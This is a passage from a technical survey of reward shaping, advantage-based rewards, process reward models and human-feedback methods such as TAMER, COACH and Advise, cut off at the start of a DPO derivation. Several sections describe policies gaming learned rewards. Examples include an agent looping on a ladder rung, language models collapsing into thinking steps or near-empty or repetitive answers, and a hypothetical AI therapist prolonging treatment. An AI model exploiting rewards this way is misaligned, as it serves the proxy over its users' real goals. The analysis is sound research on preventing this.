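Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999. It concerns potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move, where $\Phi$ is the *potential*. Over a run of $T$ moves, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every state in between appears once on arrival and once on departure, with the same weight and opposite signs. If the episode ends, we set $\Phi$ to zero at the end. If it never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma < 1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded. In both cases the return from $s_0$ changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. Writing a prime for quantities under the shaped reward, every policy has

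$$V'^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad A'^\pi(s,a) = A^\pi(s,a).$$

Shaping therefore doesn't change which policies are best. It doesn't change the exact policy gradient either, so it can only affect how quickly and reliably a learner finds a good policy.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this theorem and its limits. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without assumptions about how the environment responds, no other reward added to transitions is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. A later result shows that for Q-learning, an algorithm that updates a table of action values, shaping with $\Phi$ has the same effect as starting every entry for state $s$ at $\Phi(s)$, provided the agent's choices depend only on the differences between entries. The potential therefore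 acts as an initial estimate of the values, which the learner can correct if it is wrong.

#### Where the cancellation fails

The guarantee depends on details of the shaping calculation that are easy to get wrong. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as the potential and argue that wrong scores can slow learning but can't change the best policy. They check this on a task with $\gamma = 0.9$ in which two forward moves end the episode with a reward of 1, while the alternative gives a reward of $-0.1$ and leads back to the start. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward.

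However, their check gave the end state a non-zero potential, which the theorem doesn't allow. If every state, including the end, had a potential of −10, shaping would change the best policy. Finishing would have a return of 2.8, while staying at the start would earn 0.9 per step forever, for a discounted return of 9. With the end state's potential at zero, finishing is worth 10.9 and beats staying by 1.9, the same margin as without shaping. Learned potentials need particular care because a value network might rate a plausible but wrong finished answer at 0.8, and the answer keeps that 0.8 unless the code replaces it with zero.

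The same method has a problem when goals change. A planner gives the agent a series of subgoals, and the algorithm scores the states before and after each move by the subgoal in force when the move began. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal with a score of 1, and the same state scores 0.1 for the next subgoal. The agent gains 1 on arrival but loses only 0.1 on departure, so it keeps 0.9 that no later term cancels. The proof by Hounwanou and colleagues does not account for this. Scoring the arrival by the new subgoal restores the cancellation. The problem does not arise when a prompt stays fixed throughout an answer.

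Potentials that change during training need the same matching. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 extension that lets the potential change at every step, as long as the algorithm scores a state with the same version of the potential when the agent arrives and when it leaves. Code that replays old experience can easily pair an old departure score with a new arrival score, which breaks the guarantee.

### The optimal advantage as a reward

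Let $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ be the value, action value and advantage under an optimal policy. With $\Phi = V^*$, the average shaped reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

When the optimal advantage is used as the reward, the best action in each state earns 0 on average, and every worse action earns a negative amount. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves from this that the exact optimal advantage has the same optimal policies as the original reward.

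The proof works for any reward function whose highest value in every state is 0. No return can exceed 0 because no reward is positive, and the agent can always achieve a return of 0 by choosing an action with reward 0 in each state. The optimal value is therefore 0 everywhere, and each action's optimal $Q$ equals its immediate reward, so an agent that takes the action with the highest reward at each step is optimal. The discount makes no difference because it only multiplies the optimal value of the next state, which is 0.

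#### People who judge regret

Nobody knows $V^*$ for a realistic task, but people may supply something like $A^*$ without meaning to. In games and robotics, annotators often compare short clips of behaviour, called *segments*. The standard model assumes that they prefer the segment with more reward inside it, its *partial return*. Knox and colleagues assume instead that people judge *regret*, the amount by which a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. For $k$ moves with predictable results and no discount,

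$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose a delivery agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. In one segment it takes two steps toward the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because the agent in the second segment wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret and predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first segment. An earlier study by several of the same researchers found that regret explained a set of human preferences better than partial return did.

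The partial return and regret models use the same loss, but the first sums rewards and the second sums optimal advantages. If a developer assumes partial return when people are judging regret, the developer therefore trains a network toward $A^*$ while treating it as a reward model.

The models predict the same preference between two finished answers to one prompt, because the regret of an answer is $V^*(x) - R(x,y)$ and $V^*(x)$ cancels in the comparison. They differ in a dialogue with several turns, where an annotator may prefer a clarifying question because of the better answer it will lead to. Developers usually train on each reply's score alone, as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues point out that the regret model justifies this practice, since an optimal advantage already accounts for later turns.

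#### What learned errors do in loops

A learned advantage is never exact, and training on comparisons between segments of equal length cannot correct a constant error. Adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change the model's predictions about which segment is preferred. The best action in a state may then score above or below 0, and the theorem no longer applies.

In the delivery task, walking into a wall wastes one step, so its optimal advantage is −1. If the learned scores are 1.2 too high everywhere, walking into the wall earns 0.2 each time. An agent five steps from the destination can then earn 6 by going straight there, or an unlimited amount by walking into the wall repeatedly. If the scores are too low everywhere, every loop loses reward, and the agent will do almost anything to end the episode, even in a task where continuing is best. Choosing the highest-scoring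 action in each state avoids both failures, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of the actions.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with simulated judges who followed the regret model. They compared an agent that picked the action with the highest learned score at each step with one that treated the scores as rewards and maximized their sum. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the most rewarding loop's total reward predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

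Including comparisons that contained moves after the end of an episode, which all have zero reward, brought the highest score in each state closer to 0. Subtracting each state's highest score removed the difference between the agents. Knox and colleagues advise against this subtraction because it could change the optimal policy if people were judging partial return after all.

The mistake also helped Q-learning, which needed less experience with a learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward, because the scores showed immediately which moves were good. All these preferences were simulated, so the experiments show what follows if people base their preferences on regret. The evidence that they do comes from the earlier study.

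### When the means earn more than the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a reward function that mixes reward with value. Its example has three states. In the *common state*, the agent can stay or try to move to the *means*, which succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. In the means, it can stay or move to the *end*, from which it always returns to the common state. The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the means and $M$ in the end. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward per step.

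With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps per cycle: 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. Suppose a proxy reward is correct except at the means, where it gives $M/20 = 1$ instead of −1.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 19/102 = 0.19 | 21/102 = 0.21 |
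| Move to the means and stay there | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy stays at the means forever and gets the worst possible true reward. The end gives 20 times as much proxy reward as the means, but reaching it sends the agent back for another long wait. The agent stays at the means only if that wait is long enough, which requires $\epsilon$ below 1/19. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, always moving on would earn 1.75 per step under the proxy, so the agent would behave well.

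In a task that never terminates, the value of a state is the total reward above the long-run average that the agent can expect from there. Relative to the common state, the means state has a value of 18.6 and the end state 19.8. The proxy is almost exactly 90% reward and only 10% value, but in this case about 6% value is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst policy once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

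The same values do no harm when used as a potential. The agent then gains 18.6 on reaching the means and 1.2 on reaching the end, and loses 19.8 on returning to the common state, so the cycle adds nothing to its total reward. Staying at the means also adds nothing, so the agent there still gets its true reward of −1.

#### How preference training produces the mixture

Marklund and colleagues also show how value can get into a learned reward. They assume that people judge a segment by its rewards plus the value of its last state, while the training method is based on rewards alone. If each comparison shows two moves from the same state, to $s_1$ and $s_1'$, people prefer the first with probability $\sigma(V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_1'))$. The method fits $\sigma(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1'))$ to these choices. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward $\hat r$ equals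 $V^*$ plus a constant. In the three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, using this reward leads to the worst policy whenever $M$ is above about 1.01.

These judges make nearly the same choices as those who judge regret. The regret model also subtracts the value of the starting state, but that cancels when both segments start in the same state. The outcomes differ because the learned reward in Marklund and colleagues' analysis depends only on the state, while the learned function in Knox and colleagues' analysis also depends on the action. With the state-only reward, an agent that stays at the means collects the means' high value again at every step. The function that includes the action can instead give staying at the means its optimal advantage, which is −1.2. Even with such a function, comparisons of single moves from the same state can't distinguish $A^*$ from $Q^*$, since the two differ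 only by an amount that depends on the state. To separate them, the data must include segments that start in different states.

#### Which tasks are fragile

Marklund and colleagues name two conditions that make a task sensitive to this error. Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

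The paper gives an example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent must climb a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward in 2018 stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent can collect the learned reward for the top rung repeatedly. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward model favours short periods without the compulsion. A cure would end the sessions and therefore the rewards, so the therapist could collect more reward by repeating short exercises and never moving to longer ones.

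The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many tasks with both properties, but they leave a general proof to future work. Their definition also requires the learned reward to be an exact weighted average of reward and value, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

Reasoning by language models appears to have both properties. A correct final answer ends the episode, so the policy can collect that reward only once. Until it reaches the length limit, the policy can keep writing promising steps, which have no true reward.

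### Any policy's advantage, but not its Q

Process reward models trained on rollouts predict the action value $Q^\mu$ of the policy $\mu$ that writes the rollouts. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether this number can serve as the step's reward. They prove that the advantage of $\mu$ can, whatever policy $\mu$ is. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected true return of policy $\pi$, and $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ its expected return when each step's reward is $A^\mu$, then

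$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

This is potential shaping with $\Phi = V^\mu$. $J(\mu)$ is the same for every policy $\pi$, so both rewards rank policies in the same order, even if $\mu$ is poor.

The action value $Q^\mu$ has no such guarantee, as a counterexample shows. From state $a$, the agent moves to $b$ or $c$ with no reward. At $b$ it can finish with a reward of 1 or 0, and at $c$ with a reward of 2/3 or 1/2. The policy $\mu$ moves to $b$ and would choose the lower reward at either $b$ or $c$. $Q^\mu$ is therefore 0 for moving to $b$ and 1/2 for moving to $c$.

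| Path | True return | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$, better finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| $b$, worse finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| $c$, better finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| $c$, worse finish | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of $Q^\mu$ goes to $c$ and loses a third of the available return. The first 1/2 at $c$ enters the sum twice, once as a forecast and once as part of the reward that follows. The sums of $A^\mu$ equal the true returns here because $\mu$ earns 0.

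The agent has to add up the advantages over successive steps. At $a$, the advantage of moving to $c$ is 1/2 and the advantage of moving to $b$ is 0, so picking the higher immediate score would again lead to $c$. Picking the action with the highest advantage at each step is reliable only when the advantages are those of the optimal policy.

Jia and colleagues also bound the loss in true return that an inaccurate advantage can cause. The loss grows at most in proportion to the number of steps and to the typical size of the error, with a further factor for how poorly the training data covers the states a policy might visit. A developer can avoid this loss by subtracting successive outputs of one value network instead of training a network to predict advantages. If the value network rates a state 0.3 too high, the agent gains an extra 0.3 on entering the state and loses it on leaving, whereas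 an advantage network that rates a repeatable step 0.3 too high gives the agent an extra 0.3 at every repetition.

### Training on progress

If exact advantages leave the goal unchanged, the reason to use them is faster learning. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, report that earlier step scores made from rollouts had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. They propose to reward *progress*, the change in the chance of success that a step causes, and to measure it with a separate policy called the *prover*. In their method, the policy gradient gives step $a_t$ the weight

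$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) + \alpha A^\mu(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term.

The prover has to differ from the policy. If $\mu = \pi$, the extra term only repeats information that the policy gradient already uses. A prover that is too weak fails after almost every step, and one that is too strong succeeds after almost every step, so neither separates good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues got good results with a prover that makes several attempts and keeps the best. Suppose one attempt succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% of the time after a bad one. With ten attempts, the chances become 65% and 18%, so the gap grows from 8 to 47 percentage points. With 500 attempts, both chances are nearly 100% and the gap almost disappears. A prover can even be weaker than the policy it helps to train, as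 long as it succeeds more often after some steps than after others.

The weight for a step includes only that step's progress. If it also included all later progress, the changes in value would sum to the final reward minus $V^\mu(s_t)$. The extra term would then be the outcome reward with a baseline, and the average update would point in the same direction as training on outcomes alone. Because Setlur and colleagues' method leaves out later progress, it can change what the policy explores, but the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, a policy that always finishes well has action values of 1 for $b$ and 2/3 for $c$, while the progress terms are 0 and 1/2. If $\alpha$ is above 2/3, the step to $c$ gets the larger weight, and training moves toward the worse branch.

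Setlur and colleagues trained networks to predict progress and used them with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Compared with training on an outcome reward model, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth as many samples. The trained policies also solved hard problems that the original model failed to solve even with a very large number of attempts. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because a useful step earns credit even when the rest of the answer is wrong.

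Progress also helped when the model searched for an answer without further training. A search that keeps the partial answers with the highest $Q$ can keep one whose latest step lowered its chance of success by 0.05 and drop one whose latest step raised it by 0.20. Searching with both $Q$ and progress was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome model to choose among finished answers. The two methods differ in both the scorer and the use of search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of progress.

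### Training on summed scores for correctness

Scores for whether each step is correct are not values, but summing them can create the same incentive. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained a process reward model on human labels of step correctness and used its scores to train three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When each step's return was the sum of the scores from that step on, training collapsed almost immediately. The models learned to write thinking steps, which scored well, and never went on to solve the problem.

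In one example from the training data, an answer has three thinking steps followed by six solution steps and ends in a wrong result. The reward model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores, but the early steps scored so high that the summed returns of the three thinking steps were still 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. Training on these returns made the thinking steps more likely and most of the solution steps less likely. A model can make both changes by stopping before the solution.

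Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. The return of each step up to the worst one is the worst step's score, and the return of each later step is 0. In practice, they use a smooth version that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores. On the same answer, all nine returns became negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest, −0.32.

The minimum has a telescoping form too. If $m_t$ is the lowest score up to step $t$, the changes $m_t - m_{t-1}$ after the first step add up to the final minimum minus the first score. An extra step can lower this total but can't raise it, so padding brings no benefit. But the minimum replaces the true reward, whereas a potential is added to it. The policy then learns to avoid low scores, which it can do without solving the problem. One way is to give very short answers, since fewer steps give fewer chances of a low score. Cheng and colleagues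 list answers with one step or none among the exploits they observed.

With the minimum, training on step scores alone matched training on a verifier's rewards in about 30% as many training steps. Adding verifier rewards for a tenth of the problems reduced the exploits further and gave the best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an average accuracy of 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. The verifier sometimes accepted long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and a batch of these could make training collapse within five updates.

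## Human feedback applied to the reward, the values or the policy

A person can also guide training by watching an agent act and pressing a button for "good" or "bad". Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, call this *evaluative feedback* and distinguish it from *corrective feedback*, which tells the agent what it should have done. A "good" could be evidence of a reward, a high long-run value, an advantage or the right action, and each interpretation leads to a different algorithm.

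### What people mean by "good"

Suppose a virtual dog can reach its goal by crossing forbidden cells, by a safe detour or by the shortest safe route, with returns of 0, 6 and 10 respectively. Its first step commits it to the detour. A trainer who scores long-run value would give that step a 6. A trainer who labels actions as right or wrong would mark it wrong, because a better route exists. A trainer who scores advantage would compare the 6 with the dog's average return under its current policy, so the feedback would be positive if that average is below 6 and negative if it is above.

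MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues ran an experiment much like this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants watched a dog take one route twice and then take the detour. They rated every step from −50 to 50, unaware that the researchers had scripted the moves. The table shows their average rating for the first step of the detour, next to the advantage that the invented returns imply.

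| Dog's earlier route | Advantage of the detour | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden cells | +6 | +9.8 |
| Detour | 0 | −18.3 |
| Shortest safe route | −4 | −10.8 |

Participants praised the same step after bad behaviour and criticised it otherwise, so their ratings depended on the policy. A reward, an optimal action value or a label for the right action would be the same in all three rows. But the ratings don't match the advantage exactly. The advantage is zero when a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, yet participants rated that step well below zero. The ratings in the last two rows did not differ reliably.

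### TAMER: predict the feedback and follow it

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They assume that a trainer has already considered an action's later effects, which makes the feedback more like an action value than a reward. TAMER fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to the feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction:

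$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a').$$

The agent never adds up predicted feedback over time, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions that earns praise. The model learns only when the trainer presses a button, because silence may only mean the trainer has stopped paying attention.

In fast tasks, the algorithm also has to work out which action the trainer's feedback refers to. For a task with steps of about 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that feedback comes 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action. If feedback comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

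Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average, while the best of the other methods in the comparison cleared about 5. Some of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. TAMER therefore learns quickly but can level off early, which is a reason to combine it with the true reward when one is available.

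TAMER can also unlearn good behaviour when praise becomes weaker. Suppose $\hat H$ is 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, and the trainer gives a single press worth 1 for staying. An update that moves the prediction for staying halfway to 1 lowers it to 2.5, so the agent starts moving. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot.

### COACH: treat the feedback as an advantage

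MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the feedback $f_t$ where the policy gradient has the advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The person does the critic's job, so the algorithm needs no value network. Praise always makes the action more likely, however faint it is. A trainer can also stop praising an action once the agent has adopted it, since its advantage is then close to zero. To let one press affect several earlier actions, COACH keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading sum of the recent gradients $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$.

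With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three and failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. One of the researchers did all the training, using the strategies COACH was designed for, and the results are qualitative.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the trainer gives another kind of feedback. Their variant of COACH keeps the whole trace and discounts later feedback, so each action's gradient is multiplied by the discounted sum of the feedback from that action onward. This sum is the return if the feedback is a reward, while for advantage feedback the later terms average to zero, leaving the action's own advantage. The policy gradient is correct on average in either case. The original COACH ignores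 the discount and can settle on the wrong policy.

Shah and colleagues extend the result to labels of 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, but their argument assumes that the labels never stop. If an episode ends at the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent five steps away earns a discounted return of 4.1 by going straight there and 5.3 by stepping forward and back forever. Labels of 0 and −1 would remove the incentive to go back and forth, because the highest reward in every state would be 0, as with the optimal advantage.

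### Advise: treat the feedback as a noisy label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, read "right" and "wrong" as labels on the action. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability $C$. Let $\Delta_{s,a}$ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for action $a$ in state $s$. Taken alone, the probability that the action is right is

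$$\frac{C^{\Delta_{s,a}}}{C^{\Delta_{s,a}} + (1-C)^{\Delta_{s,a}}}.$$

If each state has exactly one right action, labels on the other actions count as well. The feedback then implies the policy

$$\pi_F(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_{s,j}} \propto \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_{s,a}}.$$

Advise multiplies this by $\pi_R$, the policy the agent learned from the true reward, and rescales the result so the probabilities sum to 1. To get $\pi_R$, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each action value and estimates how likely each action is to be the best.

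Suppose the agent's own experience gives left a probability of 30% and right 70%. The trainer has labelled left as correct three times and as wrong once, so $\Delta = 2$. With $C = 0.8$, each net label multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds of left go from 3:7 to 48:7, a probability of 87%. With $C = 0.55$, the same labels raise it only to 39%, and with $C = 0.5$ they have no effect.

Griffith and colleagues stress that Advise never converts feedback into a reward or a value. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting labels does this in effect. The formula supports the objection, since it adds $\Delta_{s,a}\log\frac{C}{1-C}$ to the logarithm of the agent's own probability. Advise still gives the feedback a principled weight, based on how reliable the labels are.

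That weight relies on two assumptions. The first is that the labels are independent, but a trainer who misjudges an action once may do so every time. At $C = 0.8$, ten identical mistakes multiply the odds in favor of the wrong judgment by about a million. The second is that each label indicates whether the action is the best one, but the participants in the dog experiment praised a mediocre action when it was an improvement.

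### One feedback model, four ways to use it

TAMER, COACH and Advise differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about where feedback should enter the learner. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) isolated this question by training $\hat H$, freezing it, and giving it to the same learner in four ways.

The learner was SARSA(λ), which estimates action values and usually picks the action with the highest value. If we ignore its eligibility trace, SARSA(λ) moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $R + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The weight $\beta$ sets the influence of the feedback.

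- *Reward shaping* replaces $R(s,a)$ with $R(s,a) + \beta\hat H(s,a)$.
- *Q augmentation* replaces $Q(s,a)$ with $Q(s,a) + \beta\hat H(s,a)$ everywhere.
- *Action biasing* makes the same replacement, but only when the agent chooses an action.
- *Control sharing* picks the action with the highest $\hat H$ with probability $\min(\beta,1)$, and otherwise lets the learner choose.

#### The experiment

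In *mountain car*, a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. In *cart pole*, a cart must keep a pole upright, and each step with the pole up gives a reward of +1. The mountain car experiments used feedback models from two trainers, whom Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, had chosen from 19 participants because one was typical and the other was the best. One of the researchers trained the cart pole model.

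Each mountain-car result averages at least 40 runs of 500 episodes. The cart-pole runs lasted 150 episodes. A method fully succeeded if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and TAMER alone on both total reward and reward at the end of the run. The table shows each method's results at its best weight.

| Method | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Met all four | Met all four |
| Control sharing | Met all four | Met all four |
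| Q augmentation | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, TAMER only at the end | Met all four, but scored below the two methods above |
| Reward shaping | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, TAMER only at the end | No significant change from SARSA(λ) |

A developer doesn't know the best weight in advance, so Knox and Stone also varied the weight $\beta$. They looked at the result with the worst weight, the range of weights that helped, and whether any weight worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, with neither clearly better than the other, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

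#### Why changing only the choice of action helped

Knox and Stone's explanation is that feedback is most useful for guiding exploration. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly, while the learner still estimates values from the true reward. Reward shaping affects exploration only after the altered reward has changed the values.

For example, suppose going left is worth 10 and going right 9, but the trainer wrongly prefers right, with $\hat H = 1$ for right and −1 for left. With action biasing at $\beta = 1$, right scores 10 and left scores 9, so the agent goes right. If $\beta$ shrinks by 2% per episode, as it did in the 2010 experiments, the agent goes left after 35 episodes, provided it has tried both actions often enough to learn their values. With reward shaping, the feedback enters the learned values and accumulates. An average $\hat H$ of 0.5 over 100 steps adds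 50 to the undiscounted return, and that error stays in $Q$ until new experience corrects it.

Q augmentation is harder to explain this way. Substituting $Q + \beta\hat H$ into SARSA's update is equivalent to using the reward

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\beta\hat H(s',a') - \beta\hat H(s,a).$$

The extra terms have the form of potential-based shaping, with a potential that also depends on the action, so they cancel along a run instead of accumulating. Knox and Stone note that the method is nearly equivalent to an existing form of shaping. They also kept its weight constant while reducing the weights of the other three methods, so its weaker results could come from the schedule as well as from the change to the update.

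#### Starting values and late feedback

The ranking also depends on the learner's starting values. Knox and Stone's 2010 study tested eight methods on mountain car, starting $Q$ either at 0, which is optimistic when every step gives a reward of −1, or at about −120. With optimistic values, an action's estimated value falls once the agent tries it, so steering the agent toward good actions soon makes the others look better. From this start, only reward shaping consistently beat SARSA(λ) over the last 100 episodes. The 2012 experiments used pessimistic values, which suit action biasing and control sharing better.

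One of the eight methods turned the feedback into a potential for each state, $\Phi(s) = \max_a \hat H(s,a)$, and had little effect. Knox and Stone infer that feedback mostly ranks the actions within a state and contains little information about which states are better. If so, a potential that depends only on the state discards most of the information in the feedback.

In a second experiment in 2012, a trainer could start giving feedback while the agent was already learning from the true reward. The weight $\beta$ increased in situations the trainer had recently judged and decayed elsewhere. Both action biasing and control sharing did better than SARSA(λ) alone, even when the feedback began after 20 or 25 episodes. With only three runs per condition, the differences were not statistically significant.

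### A second comparison gives a different order

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. A simulated teacher supplied the labels, and the learner stored its values in a lookup table. Scores in the table below are relative to the maximum possible reward, and 0 means the method matched the same learner without feedback. In the "perfect" case, the teacher labelled every action correctly. In the "moderate" case, it labelled half of them, with 80% accuracy.

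| Method | Pac-Man, perfect | Frogger, perfect | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Action biasing beat reward shaping in all eight comparisons, including four with rarer or less reliable labels, though often by small margins. This agrees with Knox and Stone's results. But control sharing came last in all eight, so changing only the choice of action is not enough to make a method work. Griffith and colleagues explain that control sharing can let the feedback determine the action even when it contains little information. This problem was less likely in Knox and Stone's work because they used a finished model that generalized to new states.

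Reward shaping also needed careful tuning. In Frogger, any feedback reward above 1 could trap the agent in endless loops, so Griffith and colleagues set it to 1, compared with 100 for action biasing. On a larger Frogger map with 33,360 states, the settings from the small map made all three older methods almost useless, while Advise still helped. But Advise needs an estimate of $C$, and when the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 removed most of the benefit. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but overconfidence can lead to a worse policy when labels are rare.

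### Neural networks and language-model advisers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared neural-network versions of TAMER and COACH in Minecraft. The agents saw only pixels and learned the task only from human feedback. Deep COACH starts with image features learned without feedback, and it reuses stored stretches of experience that end with the trainer pressing a feedback button. It also keeps the policy's action probabilities close together, so that a few presses can change which action is most likely.

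Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both soon learned to walk reliably to a gold block, while the original COACH with a linear policy did not. Deep COACH also learned to patrol the edge of a room in regular circuits with fewer than 100 feedback presses. On that task, Deep TAMER stopped often and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. The evidence is thin because there were only five trials on the first task and three on the second, and the only trainers were two of the researchers. It also compares two complete algorithms, so it can't show whether feedback works better when applied to the reward, the values or the choice of action.

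*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extends Advise with a neural network trained to infer the right action from unreliable labels, and combines this network with a separate learner. In simulation, the method matched or beat the baselines on average.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Knox-Stone comparison with a deep network, using one feedback model in all four ways. Nor does anyone seem to have done so with a language model as the adviser. Hounwanou and colleagues, for instance, use a language model's progress scores as a potential in the reward. Bahrpeyma's survey compares twelve families of adaptive reward methods by analysis, without a shared experiment. It also leaves open how quickly guidance can change before it makes the learner unstable, which matters for any method that gradually reduces $\beta$.

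The evidence for action biasing comes from small tasks, with learners that used linear features or tables and had access to the true reward. Without a true reward, nothing corrects the trainer's mistakes as $\beta$ shrinks.

An adviser also complicates policy-gradient training of a language model, because changing the choice of tokens changes the policy that produces the answers. On the hard prompt from the earlier example, the policy finds a good opening 20% of the time. An adviser that multiplies the odds of a good opening by 4 would raise this to 50%, and the share of right answers from 10% to 25%. To estimate the original policy's gradient, the algorithm must then weight answers with good openings by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and the others by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. If a bad adviser cut good openings to 2%, each one would need a weight of 10, and a few rare answers would dominate the update.

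## Learning a policy from preferences with or without a reward model

RLHF with PPO trains a reward model on preference pairs, then samples answers from the policy and scores them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, with a loss almost identical to the reward model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives this loss from the same objective that PPO maximizes, so under ideal conditions both methods produce the same policy. In practice the resulting policies often differ, and researchers disagree about why.

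### From the objective to the loss

For a prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

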